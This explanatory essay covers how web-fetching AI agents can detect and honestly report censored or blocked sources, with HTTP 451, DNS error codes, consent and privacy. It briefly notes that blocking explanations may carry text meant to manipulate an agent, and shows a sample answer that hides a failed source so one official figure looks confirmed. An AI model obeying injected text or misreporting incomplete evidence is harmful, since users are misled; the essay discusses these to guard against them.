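None of these tests involved state censorship or pages altered to mislead, and agents may do even worse in those conditions. The passages in Chandradevan and colleagues' experiment were merely irrelevant, whereas a censored search about the dam could return ten articles that answer the question clearly and all give the same wrong number.

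### Cases that the checks can't settle

If a platform has deleted a witness's post, the control request fails in the same way as the user's, so the deletion looks like an ordinary dead link. Only a copy made before the deletion can show that the post existed.

Two genuine copies of a page can also differ, because a website may show visitors a local edition, test two headlines at once or update a death toll between requests. A valid certificate rules out a network filter as the cause, but an agent can't tell from it why the site's owner shows different text to different visitors.

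The control server may also be filtered. A server in Germany is a reasonable control for the exiles' site but a bad one for RT, which the European Union has banned. If the user's provider also blocks RT, both requests fail and the site appears to be down. The operator should therefore choose a control that suits the subject and first check it with pages known to load. Liang and colleagues put their control servers in countries with no widely known censorship and still tested for filtering there before they began.

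They also had to exclude connections with a cache on the route, which can return a stored page without contacting the website. To find these connections, they set up two servers for the same domain with a different page on each, and requested both pages in turn. If the second request returned the first server's page, a cache on the route had stored it. An agent's operator could use the same test to check that a control request reaches the site.

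The extra requests limit how often an agent can run these checks. A control request for every page would double the number of fetches, and searching in two languages on two search engines, with every search sent twice, takes eight searches for one question. It makes more sense to log every request, which takes almost no extra work, and save the other checks for failures and for facts that the answer depends on. In the dam example, the agent would run the extra searches for the death toll but not for the height of the wall.

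## Reporting what an agent could not see

When an agent can't open a source, such as an article by exiles about a dam, the user needs to know that it is missing. Two internet standards let servers signal that they have deliberately blocked something, so an agent can sometimes report the reason instead of guessing.

### Status code 451

A web server sends the status code 451, "Unavailable For Legal Reasons", when it denies access because of a legal demand. *An HTTP Status Code to Report Legal Obstacles* (Bray, 2016) defined the code after Terence Eden pointed out that 403 ("Forbidden") didn't suit the situation.

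When a server returns HTTP 451 (Unavailable For Legal Reasons), the response should explain who made the legal demand, which law applies, and which people and pages the demand covers. It should also include a "blocked-by" link identifying the organization doing the blocking, which may be an internet provider rather than the website. The 451 code doesn't show whether the page exists.

Websites that refuse visitors for legal reasons often return a status code other than 451, the one meant for that purpose. *A Bestiary of Blocking* (2018) identified 74 sites that loaded from three European locations before the EU's data protection regulation took effect and failed from all three afterward. Forty returned 403 with a page that named the regulation, and only seven returned 451. One gaming site sent an empty page with the code for "not found", which an agent would probably report as a dead link.

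When a site does use the code, it can save a lot of guesswork. The GDELT Project, which monitors world news, noticed that its crawlers were getting more 451 errors, although the same pages often loaded on a second attempt. The project's *The Strange Case Of A Rise In HTTP 451 Errors & GDPR* explains that only crawlers in EU countries received the errors, and that the successful retries came from machines elsewhere by chance. A site that distrusts a crawler's address typically returns a different code, such as 429, so the 451s suggested that a bot defense was not the cause.

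Bray warns that software can't rely on the code, because an authority may order a block and also forbid anyone to disclose it.

### DNS error codes

A DNS resolver can attach a numbered reason to its reply. *Extended DNS Errors* (Kumari, Hunt and colleagues, 2020) set out the original list of these codes, five of which concern deliberate restrictions.

| Code | Name | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Forged Answer | The resolver gave a false address for policy reasons, such as a legal duty or protection from malware |
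| 15 | Blocked | The resolver's operator blocks the site under its own security policy |
| 16 | Censored | Someone else required the operator to block the site |
| 17 | Filtered | The user asked for this kind of filtering |
| 18 | Prohibited | The server doesn't accept requests from this client |

Most major DNS software and public resolvers now support Extended DNS Error codes, though SIDN's *Extended DNS Errors used in DNS software and services* describes this support as incomplete. Nosyk, in *Extended DNS Errors*, tested seven systems in 2023 on 63 domains, most of them with deliberate faults. All seven gave the same result for only four domains, and for those they returned no code. The tests mainly covered technical faults, so they don't show how often resolvers report blocking.

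In a small test in June 2024, described in *OpenDNS plus accessible depuis la France*, Bortzmeyer (2024) used French networks to look up a pirate streaming site that was under a court-ordered block. Of 90 replies, 22 showed blocking, but only two of those carried code 16. Both included Google's explanation and a link to the order in Lumen, a public database of removal demands. The other 20 gave a useless address or falsely indicated that the site didn't exist. Disclosure was rarer still in the much larger study by Riedler and colleagues.

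The code can also be misleading. OpenDNS, a public resolver owned by Cisco, responded to the French order by withdrawing from the country. It then refused nearly every lookup from France with code 16, including one for Bortzmeyer's blog about DNS. An agent that read only the code would have wrongly reported the blog as censored, because the real reason was in the text attached to the reply.

Kumari and colleagues also warn that an attacker can insert a false code unless the DNS connection is secure, so software should use the codes only for diagnosis.

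### Proposals for clearer errors

*Structured Error Data for Filtered DNS* (Wing, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) would let resolvers add machine-readable fields for a contact address, an explanation, the name of the organization that filtered the request, and a numbered cause, such as malware or phishing. The numbered causes don't apply to code 16, so a resolver would have to describe a legal order in words. By September 2026, the proposal had reached the RFC Editor's queue, the last stage before publication as a standard.

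The free text creates a security risk because a malicious resolver could supply a fake support number. The proposal therefore restricts when an application may display these fields, and bars software from using the explanation in automated security decisions. The risk is greater for an agent, since the text may contain instructions meant to manipulate its language model. A fetching tool should pass on the code and mark the explanation as untrusted.

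Nottingham and Adrian (2026), in *DNS Filtering Transparency*, propose that a resolver send no free text, only the name of a public database and an entry number. The application would then build the link from its own list of known databases. The draft's example describes a block "due to a legal request" but uses code 17, which is meant for filtering the user asked for. Since even a standards draft can contain this mismatch, an agent shouldn't infer the reason for a block from the code alone.

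### What a useful report contains

Most failures won't come with any of these codes, so the agent has to write its own account. Suppose it runs on the laptop of a user in the country with the collapsed dam. It finds the exiles' headline in its search results but can't open the article.

| Item | Entry for the dam |
|---|---|
| What the agent sought | The death toll, and the exiles' article on it |
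| Vantage point and time | The user's home connection, Tuesday, 14:05 to 14:50 UTC |
| What failed | Three connections to the site, each reset just after the request named it |
| Likely causes | Deliberate blocking (likely), a fault at the site (possible) |
| What the agent tried | Searches in two languages and a web archive, but no request through another country |
| Effect on the answer | Every article it could read came from a state outlet |

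The agent could hide the failure:

> Nine people died in the dam collapse, according to several news reports.

Or it could disclose it:

> State media report nine deaths, but the real toll may be much higher. A search result from a news site run by exiles gives 140. I tried to open that article three times from your connection on Tuesday afternoon, and it failed each time, probably because something on the network blocks the site. I found no archived copy and haven't tried from another country, so I can't confirm either figure.

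The first answer describes the reports accurately, but the word "several" makes one official figure look independently confirmed. With the second, which is based on the same evidence, the user also learns how much to trust that evidence. The agent can leave out technical details, such as the resets, unless the user asks.

An agent's answer would soon become unreadable if it described every failed request at this length. The agent should mention a missing source in its answer only when that source could change the conclusion, and record other failures in the log.

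### "No evidence" and "no access"

An agent that reports "I found no evidence of a higher toll" implies that it looked where such evidence would probably be. If it only tried to look there, it can avoid that implication by reporting "I could not reach the sources."

The difference can be put in numbers. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that an independent outlet has reported a higher toll, and a working search would find such a report nine times in ten. If that search finds nothing, the chance that the report exists falls to

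(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.09

or 9 percent. If the agent can't reach any independent outlet, it will find nothing whether or not the report exists, so the chance stays at 50 percent. It may even rise, because a government has more reason to block an outlet that contradicts it.

AI systems that check facts can confuse the two cases. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), an AI judge checked 6,852 citations and labeled 2.74 percent "unverifiable". In 23.9 percent of those judgments, its reasoning mentioned refused access, such as a 403 error from a publisher or a page that wouldn't load. The judge often hit paywalls when checking medical citations, so a reader who took the label at face value might wrongly conclude that these citations were less reliable.

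Even a search that appears to work can leave out articles without any notice. An agent should therefore say what it searched, as in "none of the ten results I read gives a higher figure", instead of suggesting that it searched everywhere.

### Whether to call it censorship

Some people think an agent should name censorship when it sees signs of it. Users rarely know what a connection reset is, and Nottingham warns in *DNS Filtering Details for Applications* that they mistake legal blocks for technical faults. An agent that reports only "the page failed to load" helps the censor, because covert censorship depends on users making that mistake.

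Others think the agent should describe only the failure, without calling it censorship. A reset may come from an overloaded server, and a false accusation would make users doubt the agent's later warnings. The word "censorship" also covers very different things. Code 16 applies equally to a ban on an exile newspaper and a court order against pirated rugby broadcasts. The word does not appear in Bray's standard, and in *Is HTTP 451 suitable for GDPR blocking?* (2018), Eden rejects the view that 451 is only for government censorship. The current version of Nottingham and Adrian's draft replaced "censorship" in its name with "filtering".

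An agent can address both sides' concerns by naming the act and whoever ordered it when a document, such as a court order or a published blocklist, records them. "A French court ordered this site blocked for piracy" is more informative than "censored". Without a document, the agent should describe the failure and give blocking as a likely cause if the evidence supports it.

An agent should be even more careful when explaining its own refusals, because the reasons models give can be misleading, as Suzor points out in *An Export We Don’t Want*. A log from the filter or fetching tool is better evidence than the model's explanation.

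### Who may authorize a request through another country

Bray notes that people can often get around a legal block with a VPN or the Tor network. An agent could do the same, but it's unclear whose permission the agent would need.

One view is that the user should decide, since the user asked the question and may face the consequences. But an employer may own the laptop, and the agent's operator may be legally responsible for the connection it supplies, so there is a case for having the operator set a rule in advance. An AI company could reply that its servers already fetch pages from abroad for millions of users without asking them each time.

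The risk depends on where the traffic starts. A fetch from a company's server abroad is hidden from the user's local network, but a VPN on the user's laptop is visible there and may be illegal. The operator's standing permission seems enough for fetching from the server, but using a VPN should also require the user's specific consent.

Neither can give permission on the website's behalf. If a streaming service blocks a country because it lacks the rights to show a film there, sending a request from another country to check that the site works is much easier to defend than sending one to retrieve the film.

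### Local law and disclosure

A provider that receives a blocking order can comply openly, comply quietly, fight the order or leave the country. DNS companies have already had to choose, and their choices are a useful guide for AI companies.

Google's public resolver obeys orders to block sites in Belgium, France, Italy and Portugal. According to Google's *Blocking Behavior*, the resolver refuses the lookup openly, sometimes with error code 16, and Google publishes the list of countries. Complying keeps the service available, and refusing openly tells users why a site is missing. But a company willing to comply may attract more orders. TorrentFreak's *EU-Funded DNS Provider Must Block Pirate Sites, French Court Rules* reports that in April 2026 a Paris court ordered another resolver, DNS4EU, to block 37 domains.

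A resolver that leaves a country avoids taking part in the blocking, but leaving can hurt users more than the blocking order would have. When OpenDNS withdrew from France, people who had set up their networks to use it lost nearly all access until they changed resolver. Quad9, a resolver that protects users from malicious sites, decided to stay in France and keep the blocks in place while it appealed. It argued that leaving would expose its users to security and privacy risks.

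The hardest case is an order that also forbids disclosure. A company might reasonably accept some secrecy to keep running a service that people depend on. But users who don't know that an answer is incomplete can't look for the rest, and the Oversight Board wants AI companies to disclose when legal restrictions or government pressure have probably shaped an answer. A company could post a general notice that legal restrictions affect answers in a country without revealing any particular order. If the law forbids even that, an assistant that presents restricted answers as complete is deceiving its users, and the company has a much stronger reason to leave the country.

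### When checking is dangerous

OONI relies on volunteers to test for blocked sites and warns them about the risks before they start. An internet provider, employer or government that monitors the connection can see that someone is running the tests. Opening some of the sites may be illegal, and possible consequences include fines, imprisonment and physical assault. OONI knows of no user who has suffered these consequences and calls the risks speculative, but it still urges volunteers to consult a local lawyer. Volunteers can choose which sites to test and keep their results private.

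An agent's user may not get to make any of these choices. Someone who asks how many people died may not expect their laptop to contact a banned exile site, let alone three times in 45 minutes. In the mailing-list discussion *On the ethics of soliciting measurements and informed consent*, an early contributor observed that OONI had been so hard to install that the effort stood in for informed consent. As the software became easier to use, the project needed to explain the risks better. An agent requires no such effort, so its operator can't assume users understand what it does.

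In countries where visiting banned sites is dangerous, an on-device agent should ask the user before it first contacts a sensitive site and before any retry. It should name the site and explain who could see the visit. Automatic checks should run on the company's servers abroad or use results that OONI has already published, so that the user's device sends the site no new traffic. The agent should never use the user's connection to test sites that the task doesn't require.

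Looking up the reason for a block can be risky too. Anyone watching the network who saw the user visit a database of blocking orders could infer that the user had tried to open a banned site. Nottingham and Adrian therefore forbid applications to open links to such databases automatically without a proxy or similar protection. An agent that follows every link it receives without that protection would break the rule.

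A detailed log of failed requests also shows which banned sites a person tried to read. OONI's data policy is a partial model for protecting users. OONI records the time, country and network of each test and tries to remove IP addresses, but warns that a saved page or its headers may still contain one. It also publishes results by default and rarely deletes them, which suits a public archive but would be reckless for a private assistant.

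An agent's log should include the country and network, but it rarely needs the full IP address or the whole page. The operator should delete the log after a short time, let the user delete it sooner, and share it only with the user's consent. The answer may be the most revealing record, since it stays in the chat history and names the site the agent couldn't reach. A user at risk should be able to choose a shorter notice, such as "I couldn't reach some independent sources, so this figure may be too low."
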